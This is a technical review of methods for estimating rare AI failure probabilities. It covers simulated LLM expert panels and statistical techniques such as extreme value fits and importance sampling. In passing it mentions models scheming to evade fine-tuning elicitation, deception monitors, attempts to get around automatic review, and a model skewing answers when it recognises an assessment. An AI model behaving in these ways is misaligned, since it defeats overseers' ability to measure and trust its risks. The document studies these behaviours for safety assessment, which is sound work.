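Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi procedure closely follows the human version of Delphi. An analyst writes a description of the quantity and a package of evidence. The software then starts several copies of a language model, usually five, and gives each a role, such as malware analyst, threat intelligence analyst or compliance officer. Each copy gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons without seeing the others' answers. Another copy acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments on each side. The simulated experts then confirm or revise their answers, and the software takes the mean, or the median if the estimates are lopsided.

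In symbols, the estimate of expert j in round r is

q(j, r) = M(Q, E, π(j), F(r − 1))

where M is the language model, Q the question, E the evidence, π(j) the expert's role and F(r − 1) the summary of the previous round, which is empty at the start. The formula shows a weakness. In a human panel, every member brings a different mind and some private knowledge. Here M and E are the same for everyone, and only a paragraph about the expert's background differs.

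### A panel built for safety cases

Barrett and colleagues wanted probabilities for claims that no test can settle. One claim in their cyber example is that the developer would take its AI system offline within a day of learning that the safety case had failed. That depends on whether executives would follow the emergency plan when doing so costs them money.

The panel had 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sharing 40 roles that ranged from macroeconomist to technology futurist. The copies ran at a high temperature, 1.5, to make their answers vary. The panel stopped after any round in which the standard deviation of the 50 estimates was below 10 percentage points. Otherwise the copies saw a summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

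The panel was tested on 100 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that opened after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were less extreme than the human crowd's and better calibrated on these questions, even though the crowd had newer information, sometimes by more than six months. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed (p = 0.053), so disagreement may be a useful warning.

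Good calibration here does not show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones, because a forecaster who gave the base rate for every question would also be perfectly calibrated. A tendency to avoid extreme probabilities may have helped on this set, but it would be a serious fault in an estimator of rare failures.

The stopping rule is also unsuitable for small probabilities. If half the copies give 1 in 10,000 and the other half give 5%, their estimates differ by a factor of 500, but the standard deviation is only 2.5 percentage points. The software would therefore declare a consensus after one round and report about 2.5%. Unlike Cooke's weights, which are based on accuracy on test questions, the software's weights favor steady answers, so a copy that repeats the same wrong answer in every round gains influence.

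Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the cyber safety case were to hold. Seven of the answers fell between 62% and 73%. The exception was 19% for the possibility that models scheme and so get around fine-tuning, the extra training that evaluators use to bring out hidden abilities. When they ran the procedure ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points. The procedure is fairly repeatable, but that variation is large compared with the 11 points separating the top seven, so the figures give little basis for ranking them. Several of the defeaters also contain the word "may", as in "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", which makes it hard to say what observation would show that a probability of 71% was wrong.

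### Five simulated experts and nine real ones

The research organisation SaferAI put the same questions to experts and to a language model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks, including one of criminals who lock small companies' files and demand a ransom. Expected yearly damage is calculated by multiplying the number of criminal groups, the attacks per group, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. The chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, such as getting into the network. The experts estimated how these factors would change if the criminals had an AI that could solve hacking exercises up to a given difficulty.

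The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each provided 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and did so again after a workshop discussion led by superforecasters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all five roles on the simulated panel, which gave only one round of estimates because a second had made little difference in early trials. The team prompted the model to set a plausible range, check itself for overconfidence and underconfidence, and consider what its number would imply before giving a final answer.

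The model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because these factors are multiplied together, two that are each 70% lower make the product 11 times smaller. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

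The close match on probabilities gives limited reassurance about estimates of rare failures. A probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far two panels can disagree about a step that succeeds 40% of the time. Murray and colleagues suggest that this ceiling is one reason the human experts agreed more on probabilities than on quantities. But estimates of a small probability can still differ by a factor of 1,000, as when one panel says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in a million. In that respect, an estimate of a rare failure is more like the open-ended quantities, on which the model did badly.

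The simulated panel's estimate of total risk sometimes fell as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is inconsistent with the question, which defined an AI that can solve a harder exercise as also able to solve the easier ones. The model may have responded to how relevant each exercise was to the attack instead of how hard it was. The human participants saw all five exercises together, which would have helped them keep their estimates consistent. They also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

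The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the nine people did. SaferAI's researchers say this could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of variety among the roles, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Murray and colleagues write in their methodology paper that their method probably understates risk when a few very large losses dominate the total, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average and not the full spread of outcomes. They recommend modelling tail risks separately.

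One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for plausibility. The team had tested this kind of review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model before sending it to an expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging for attack steps that experts know well, but a reviewer who has never seen a failure of the relevant kind would be much less likely to notice a change from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million.

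### Tests against measured success rates

Lorenz and Fritz scored their panels against known answers from three hacking benchmarks, on which other researchers had tested between 10 and 23 AI agents. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other rates with a description of each agent, and asked for the missing number. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the other agents' average.

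On one benchmark, BountyBench, the overall correlation of at least 0.95 overstates the panels' skill. Agents repair known security flaws far more often than they discover new ones, so anyone who knows the type of task can predict much of the result. Using the average for each type as the prediction gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation was only 0.71.

The panels used the evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on the other two benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, fell from above 0.9 to below zero. Memory cannot explain the results, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall Cybench success rates without seeing the other agents' scores.

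The ranges were much worse than the point estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. A safety case for a rare failure usually needs an upper limit, so inaccurate ranges matter more than a small error in the point estimate.

### Comparisons with other panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts. The first was an earlier SaferAI project in which two human panels estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malicious software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points. But the two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so at least one was inaccurate, and a close match with one of them is weak evidence that the model's estimates were accurate.

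The second was SaferAI's ransomware study. The table gives the median estimates for the most capable AI. The last row is the product of the two medians, which shows what they would imply together.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

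The Claude panel's figures imply almost 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. The written reasons would not have explained the difference, because both panels cited the same limits on growth, including law enforcement and a saturated market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower estimates of such quantities than the same human experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 had given higher ones, so a developer cannot apply a standard correction even to models from one company.

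The estimates depended more on which language model played the roles than on the roles themselves. In the first round, two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question on average, while the same role played by two models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. In the study of malicious software, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

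The summary made each panel look more certain without bringing the two models closer together. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

The third study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The panels from both models were fairly close to the human experts in some near-term cases but diverged in others. Under strong warming, their median for 2050 was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the models matched people best near a known baseline and worst where everyone had to extrapolate.

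### The ransom question

One question in the ransomware study asked for the average ransom from a successful attack. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. In each model panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing.

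The final estimates did not show the cause, and Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned only "modest increases" in its written reasons. Lorenz and Fritz found the multiplication in the reasoning traces, which a model writes before it answers. When they reworded the question to ask for the amount paid by victims who pay, every panelist's first answer at the lowest level of AI capability was within 6% of $550,000.

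The feedback round had made matters worse. One of the Claude panelists had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. When the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, this panelist cut its estimate to $275,000 because it was an outlier. The GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its answer and explained that the others were probably answering a different question. Delphi's anonymous feedback is supposed to expose such misunderstandings, but here it also led the one Claude panelist who had understood the question to move toward the mistaken majority.

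An ambiguity of this kind changed the ransom by a factor of about three, but the error could be far larger in an estimate of a rare failure. If the panel gives a probability per task when the analyst means per year, its estimate for the agent that does a million tasks a year is wrong by a factor of a million. All five experts may make the same mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that an estimate of a tiny probability is suspect if the argument behind it has a much larger chance of being flawed. Eight of the ten panelists misread the question, which is one such flaw.

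### Whether the results carry over to rare failures

Most of the probabilities in these tests are much higher than those of rare failures. In the study of malicious software, the estimates ranged from 27% to 82%. The lowest measured rates come from BountyBench, where four of the ten agents discovered none of 40 security flaws. But by the rule of three, an agent that finds none of 40 may still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, so these results can't show whether a panel's estimate of 5% is more accurate than an estimate of 1 in a million. An average error of 5 percentage points is impressive for a success rate of 40%, but for the agent that does a million tasks a year, it would amount to 50,000 failures.

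Agreement with human experts does not validate a simulated panel, because the experts may be wrong too. A panel that perfectly reproduced the views of the engineers behind the 1975 reactor study would also have reproduced their omissions. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described calibrating simulated experts against known answers as an unresolved challenge, and noted that disagreement between human groups leaves even the human baseline uncertain.

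Adding more copies of a model helps only with the part of the error that varies between copies. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation ρ, then n copies are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 50 is worth about two independent experts, and no number of further copies could raise it above two. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation for a failure whose true probability is unknown, and the agreement within a panel does not reveal it, since a shared error looks the same as shared knowledge.

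*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a survey of 241 models from 33 developers. Averaging repeated answers reduced random variation, so differences between models and their settings accounted for 85% of the variation in averages of five, compared with 54% in single answers. But the models' answers had only a fifth of the spread found among 1,321 AI researchers. Models released since March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or the like. In the ransomware study, two models differed 19-fold on the number of attacks, which suggests that models from different companies are more independent but less dependable on unfamiliar questions.

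When the estimate is about AI itself, Jackson and colleagues worry about shared flaws and also that a capable model might recognise the assessment and skew its answers. They would still allow simulated experts but recommend combining them with human oversight, partly because policymakers are likely to trust a human panel more, even when the models forecast equally well.

### The case for simulated panels

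Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can prove that an estimate of an unobservable quantity is correct. Instead, they propose two conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. Its estimates must be accurate on similar quantities with known answers, and they must move in the right direction when the evidence changes. An estimator that fails either test is disqualified, and passing both justifies only some trust. Nobody can check human experts' estimates of such quantities either.

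This is a sensible standard, and developers could apply the second condition to rare failures without knowing the true probability. For example, they could tell the panel that the agent has lost its ability to make payments and see whether the estimated probability of financial catastrophe falls. SaferAI ran such tests, varying the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences, and the estimates responded coherently. The first condition is the difficulty, because if "similar" means another success rate on a hacking benchmark, a panel can meet it and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000 about a catastrophe.

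The other argument for simulated panels is their low cost. Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 cost $10.94 and took 11 minutes. When Lorenz and Fritz gave observations from after the original study to the ice-sheet panel, its medians fell by between 11% and 28%. They do not claim that the new medians are better.

Re-running the panel also confirmed the cause of the ransom error. But Lorenz and Fritz had a human panel's answer and a baseline figure for comparison, and the discrepancy gave them a reason to look for an error. A new kind of AI failure may have neither, so an analyst would have to read the reasoning traces even when the simulated experts agree and the estimate seems plausible.

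### Direct questions and decomposition

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for it. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) had eleven models estimate population statistics, such as how common certain health conditions are. Larger models were more accurate, but extra reasoning effort did not always help. In the existential risk survey, more reasoning barely changed the estimates and mainly raised the upper end of the models' ranges.

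SaferAI splits the question into steps, a method called decomposition. A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about the project, suspected that cybersecurity experts would do better if asked directly for the yearly risk. Krys, one of the SaferAI researchers, replied that experts in the workshops had preferred narrower questions. That shows the narrower questions were easier to answer, but not that the answers were more accurate.

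Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes the trade-off between asking experts about each step towards harm and asking for an overall judgement. Narrow questions match the evidence better and help identify which step contributes most to the risk. But a list of steps leaves out routes to harm that an expert might have allowed for in an overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different steps, in which case the combined number does not correspond to any real scenario. Risk models can include a "leak" term for unlisted causes, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity.

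Decomposition is attractive for rare failures because it turns one tiny probability into several moderate ones, which models estimate better. Suppose a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and a panel gives each a 5% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed. The product is 1 in 160,000. If each chance is really 10%, an error of the size that Lorenz and Fritz found on benchmarks, the product is 1 in 10,000, 16 times as high. It is also easy to forget to condition each estimate on the earlier failures. Among ten factors, there are 45 pairs that could be dependent, and Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume all factors are independent.

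Another approach is to split up the evidence instead of the event. *LEAP* (Chen, 2026) obtains likelihoods from the model, which are the chances of seeing each piece of evidence if the event is going to happen and if it is not, and combines them into a forecast. On the same evidence, LEAP improved most measures of accuracy and calibration across models. In principle this suits rare events, because the base rate stays in the calculation. If a failure has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and a warning sign is ten times as likely when the failure is coming, the updated probability is about 1 in 1,000. A second warning that repeats the first would wrongly raise it to about 1 in 100 if it were counted as independent, so the analyst still has to judge whether the pieces of evidence are independent.

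### Scales and reference points

Instructions that work for ordinary forecasts can badly distort estimates of very small probabilities. In one prompt from *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the model is told to give a base rate and then reasons to go higher or lower, each with its effect in percentage points. Starting with the base rate is good practice, but if that rate is 1 in 10,000, raising it by one percentage point multiplies the estimate by 101, and lowering it by one point gives a negative probability. Asking for factors, such as "three times as likely", would avoid this.

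The system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) uses more of the information inside the model. A language model assigns a probability to every number it might write next, and the system averages the possible answers with those probabilities as weights:

P = Σ w(i) × P(i) / Σ w(i)

Here P(i) is a candidate answer and w(i) is the model's probability of writing it. Repeated runs agreed to within 1%. For rare failures, a single high answer can dominate this average, a drawback it shares with Jhang's weighted candidates.

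Combining a panel's estimates raises the same problem. Suppose five experts answer 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Their mean is 1 in 450. Their median is 1 in 10,000, as is their average on a logarithmic scale, which treats each factor of ten as an equal step. The mean is more cautious, and it is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct. The logarithmic average is better if the experts are making random errors around a common value. The choice hardly matters for estimates between 30% and 70%, which may be why the three panel studies could use simple averages without much harm.

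Asking for odds or a power of ten at least makes it easy to express a small risk. This format had a very large effect on the public's answers in the survey about human extinction, but none of the three panel studies tried it on models. The studies also did not ask models to compare the likelihood of a failure with that of a known small risk, such as a fatal accident on a given flight.

The benchmark tests come closest to such a comparison, because the panel was given the other agents' success rates and estimated the hidden agent's rate relative to them. On CyberGym, the error was largest when the hidden agent was better than all the others. If reference points work the same way for rare failures, an analyst would need known risks that are both more and less likely than the unknown one.

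Using several base models has better support than the other precautions, because Lorenz and Fritz showed that it exposes disagreement that a single panel hides. Its benefit has not been shown for small probabilities, because none of these studies scored direct questions, decomposition, likelihoods or any other way of asking on events with known probabilities well below 1%.

Cooke's test questions offer a way to do so, but all three panel studies combined their simulated experts without them. For the ice sheets, Lorenz and Fritz used the equal-weight version of Cooke's model. An analyst could ask several base models to estimate the known frequencies of a set of rare events, then weight each model by its results. Unpublished failure rates that a developer has measured on its own systems would make better test questions than published accident statistics, which the models may have memorised.

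## Measuring rare failures of AI systems by sampling and extrapolation

When the system that might fail is itself a language model, its developer can run it many times and measure how often it fails. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment) and then drawing one at random, so anyone with full access to the model can see how likely it was to produce a given output. Engineers have no such information about aircraft and reactors. Researchers have used token probabilities to measure events as rare as 1 in a billion, but so far only in fairly small models and for events that a simple rule can detect.

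### Counting failures

Developers of leading models usually run them on test prompts and count the failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite two of OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The card for o1 reports that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 prompts. The card for GPT-6 Astra reports a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic review. By the rule of three, a count of zero gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

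The Clopper–Pearson method gives limits for any count. Suppose n independent runs produce k failures. The upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.025

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The lower end is the failure rate at which the chance of k or more failures is 2.5%. For 10 failures in 10,000 runs, the interval runs from 4.8 to 18 in 10,000. The method uses no approximation, so its guarantee holds for any number of runs. Researchers call such a bound "certified".

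In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify the risk of multi-turn conversations. They define a probability distribution over sequences of questions, draw conversations from it and compute a confidence interval for the chance of a catastrophic response. The lower bound reached 70% for the worst model. The guarantee covers only conversations drawn from that distribution. Certification also doesn't reduce the number of failure-free tasks needed to show that the agent meets its target, which is in the tens of billions.

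### Extreme value statistics

A test that records only "failed" or "did not fail" discards information about near misses. If each task receives a numerical severity score, an analyst can see how quickly high scores become rarer as severity increases and extrapolate to levels that nobody has observed.

The older way to do this uses block maxima. The analyst divides the scores into equal blocks, such as days, and keeps only the highest score in each. Fisher and Tippett found, and Gnedenko later formalised, that under mild conditions the distribution of such maxima approaches a single family as the blocks grow. *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial defects, gives the chance that a suitably rescaled maximum is at most x:

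G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ))

The number γ sets the shape of the tail. The block maxima method wastes data because it keeps only the highest score from each day, even when a day has five very severe scores.

The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every score above a high threshold. As Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, explains, the amounts by which scores exceed the threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If a score is above the threshold, the chance that it is above by more than y is

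(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how spread out the excesses are, and the shape ξ sets how fast the tail shrinks. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means scores cannot exceed a fixed maximum.

Suppose 1% of tasks score above the threshold, the scale is 1, and a catastrophe corresponds to a score at least 10 units above the threshold. With a shape of 0, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01 × exp(−10), or about 4.5 in 10 million. With a shape of 0.2, it is 0.01 × 3^(−5), or about 4.1 in 100,000. The second probability is about 90 times the first, even though the two tails look similar just above the threshold.

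Few data sets are large enough to show which shape is right. The standard error of an estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold. If the developer tests 10,000 tasks, 100 scores exceed the threshold, so an estimate of 0 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.2. If the shape is −0.2, scores cannot exceed the threshold by more than 5 units, so the catastrophe is impossible. The data are therefore compatible with any probability from zero to 1 in 24,000. Testing 150,000 tasks narrows the interval to about −0.05 to 0.05, which still leaves probabilities from 1 in 105 million to 1 in 330,000. Uncertainty about the scale would widen both ranges.

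Zhou shows how easily an analyst can find a false pattern. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise inside a language model seemed to raise the estimated tail shape of its toxicity scores from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009, although the pilot fit had passed a standard test. The high shape estimates were also misleading because toxicity scores could not exceed 1 and piled up near that limit. After Zhou converted the scores to log odds, the estimated shapes for four models were between −0.18 and 0, so the apparently heavy tails had come from the scoring scale.

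### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme value statistics to the probabilities inside a model. For each test query, they computed the probability p that the model gives a particular unwanted output. This number carries information even if the output never appears. They converted it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

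and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, the line is

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

A developer can extend the line to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest query among many more queries than it tested. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have a failure probability of at least 10^−8, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10^−6. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, and along the line it is multiplied by the same factor, three quarters, for each further tenfold increase in rarity. The top 1 in 10,000 queries would then have a probability of at least 10^−4.5, and the top 1 in 100,000 at least 10^−3.4, or about 1 in 2,400.

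The researchers forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000, mainly with Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000. The tail method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a lognormal curve fitted to all the scores. The tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the lognormal curve 72%, so a safety assessor who extrapolates from a curve fitted mainly to typical scores can often underestimate the risk of rare failures.

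Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact wording of an unwanted answer, which takes little compute to calculate. A model can give the same answer in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 outputs per query and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but failures that appear in a few hundred outputs are not very rare.

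Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one unwanted output during a deployment of up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. If the agent's developer estimated a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 this way and the estimate was too low by that factor, the true risk would be about 1 in 500.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing output x, and q(x) is the altered model's, each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x). With k sampled outputs, the estimated failure rate is

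(1/k) × Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] × h(x_i)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, A and B, with a total probability of 1 in 10,000. The table shows two possible alterations.

| | Original model | Balanced copy | Weight | Lopsided copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00002 |
| Failure B | 9 in 100,000 | 45% | 0.0002 | 1 in a million | 90 |

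A hundred outputs from the balanced copy contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.0002/100, or 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's true failure rate. A hundred outputs from the original model would have about a 1% chance of containing any failure.

The lopsided copy also produces about 50 failures, but they are all of type A, so the estimate is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. Failure B appears in only about one in every 10,000 batches of a hundred, and the estimate from such a batch is 90%. The method is still right on average, but almost every batch is falsely reassuring. A batch without failure B shows no sign of the problem, because all the observed weights are equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that the usual diagnostic, which measures how even the weights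 are, can look good while the sampler misses a whole class of failures. Importance sampling can therefore omit whole causes of failure, as the 1975 reactor study did.

### Small transformers and multilevel splitting

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a benchmark for such methods that Wu and Hilton set up in 2024. It used small transformers, the standard type of language model, with only one to four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, the researchers picked a token in advance, such as "tree", and the methods had to estimate how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token after a random input. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could use only about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model.

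Two kinds of importance sampling did best, and direct sampling did worst. A method that uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally, ranked in between. It splits the final activations from each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, which turns n runs into n² synthetic ones. This treats the two parts as independent.

Parulekar and Liu ranked the methods differently on the same benchmark, using true probabilities from about 4 billion inputs. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method overestimated probabilities, most of all for those tokens. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, which may explain part of the disagreement.

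They also tested multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The analyst needs a score s for how close a case is to failure and a series of levels L₁ to L_K, the last of which means failure:

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

At each level, the software discards the cases below it, copies the survivors and varies the copies slightly. If one case in ten survives each of nine levels, the probability of failure is 1 in a billion, though the software only has to estimate a probability of 1 in 10 at each level. But estimating 8% instead of 10% at each level would make the result about 7.5 times too low.

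Splitting was less biased than recombination, but its estimates for individual tokens were more scattered. The software varied the activations instead of the text and used a fitted distribution to determine which activations were realistic. Parulekar and Liu traced some large underestimates to errors in the tails of that distribution.

### Complete outputs from larger models

A real failure usually depends on a whole response rather than one token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports tests on 313 harmful queries. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled outputs per query, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched these brute-force rates with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and needed about 500 to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.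 Some of the published estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are too small for 10,000 direct samples to confirm.

Yang and colleagues reached much rarer events by training the altered copy to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original. They tested more than 300 events, such as a certain token appearing anywhere in the output. Adding up the token's probability at each step gives an accurate estimate of the true rate of these events, even if the token never appears. For events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. Its success depends on a training signal that tracks how close an output is to the event, and a token's probability is ideal for this. When the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting a database, they suggest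 a partial signal, such as the delete command alone, and report that errors grow as the signal fits the event less well.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) combines samples from several versions of a small story-writing model, each biased by a different amount towards unusual text. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this approach found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

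*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and redirects sampling effort while the model writes. The software develops many partial outputs in parallel, each with a weight. At intervals it groups similar outputs, copies outputs in groups with few members, drops some from crowded groups, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. For example, if a group's only output has a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the software replaces it with ten copies, each copy has a weight of 1 in 10,000. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the outputs that end in failure, and it is right on average however the software forms the groups.

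A single run can still be far off. For one event with a directly sampled rate of 1.24 in 100,000, the mean of 40 runs under the best grouping came within 1% of that rate, but this was largely luck, because results varied so much between runs that the mean had a standard error of about 26%. The directly sampled rate is also uncertain, because it is based on about 13 failures in a million samples. The best groupings were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and poor ones were worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average estimates were off by 14% to 26% for failures with rates between 1 in 400 outputs and 1 in 26.

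The method has an advantage if the definition of failure changes later. In one test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Importance sampling, using a copy of the model tuned to the old definition, understated the new rate by 58%. Weighted ensembles that had grouped outputs by the model's activations came within about 2% of it.

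### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

Developers often have a version of a model in which the failure is common, such as the version before safety training. Pernice and Aranguri blend such a version with the safer model, token by token, and measure the failure rate at several proportions. They found that once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as the safer model's share grows. For example, if the blend fails 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time when the safer model's share is 70%, 80% and 90%, extrapolating gives a failure rate of 0.01% for the safer model alone.

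The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B, using prompts on which the model had not failed in 100 runs. It had to distinguish prompts that produced at least one failure in 100,000 runs from prompts that produced none. It did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. The test scored only how well the method ranked the prompts, so it does not show how far the estimated failure rates were from the true ones.

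Reichherzer and colleagues did measure the error. They start from a fine-tuned model, reverse the change that fine-tuning made to its token probabilities, and exaggerate the reversal until failures are common. In their running example, the model completes a line of code that compares two secret codes. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. At the chosen level of exaggeration, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. The token probabilities of those outputs also show how fast the failure rate is changing, so one batch supplies both a point and a slope:

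ln P(target) ≈ ln P(batch) + distance × slope

Here the distance is the gap between the target model and the chosen level. The researchers admit that extending a line this far looks reckless. Between 12% and 1 in 100,000, the natural logarithm falls by 9.4, so a 12% error in the slope changes the answer threefold. In their tests, the extrapolations were mostly accurate (see the last row of the next table).

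| Method | Models | Rarest events with a checked probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained importance sampling (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, up to 2.6 billion parameters | 1 in a billion | On GPT-2, for events below 1 in 10 million, 95% of runs within a factor of about 16 |
| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | 1 in a billion | Little overall bias, wide scatter |
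| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Story-writing model with 33 million parameters | 1 in 80,000 | Spread between runs about 1.6 times the estimate |
| Extrapolation from a reversed fine-tune (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B | About 1 in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |

A factor of three is far better than anyone has shown for estimates of such small probabilities made by judgment. But the agent's target of 1 in 10 billion per task is ten times lower than the probability of the rarest event in the table. A catastrophe caused by an agent would also involve a long series of actions in a changing environment, not a single token or line of code.

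### The inputs a model will receive

Most of these methods estimate the failure rate for one fixed prompt, but a safety case needs the average rate over everything users will send. The two rates can differ greatly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used another model to rephrase 309 queries 25 times each, without trying to provoke a failure. For one query, rephrasing raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000. If one user in 1,000 chose the riskier wording and the rest used the original, the average rate would be 11 times the rate for the original wording.

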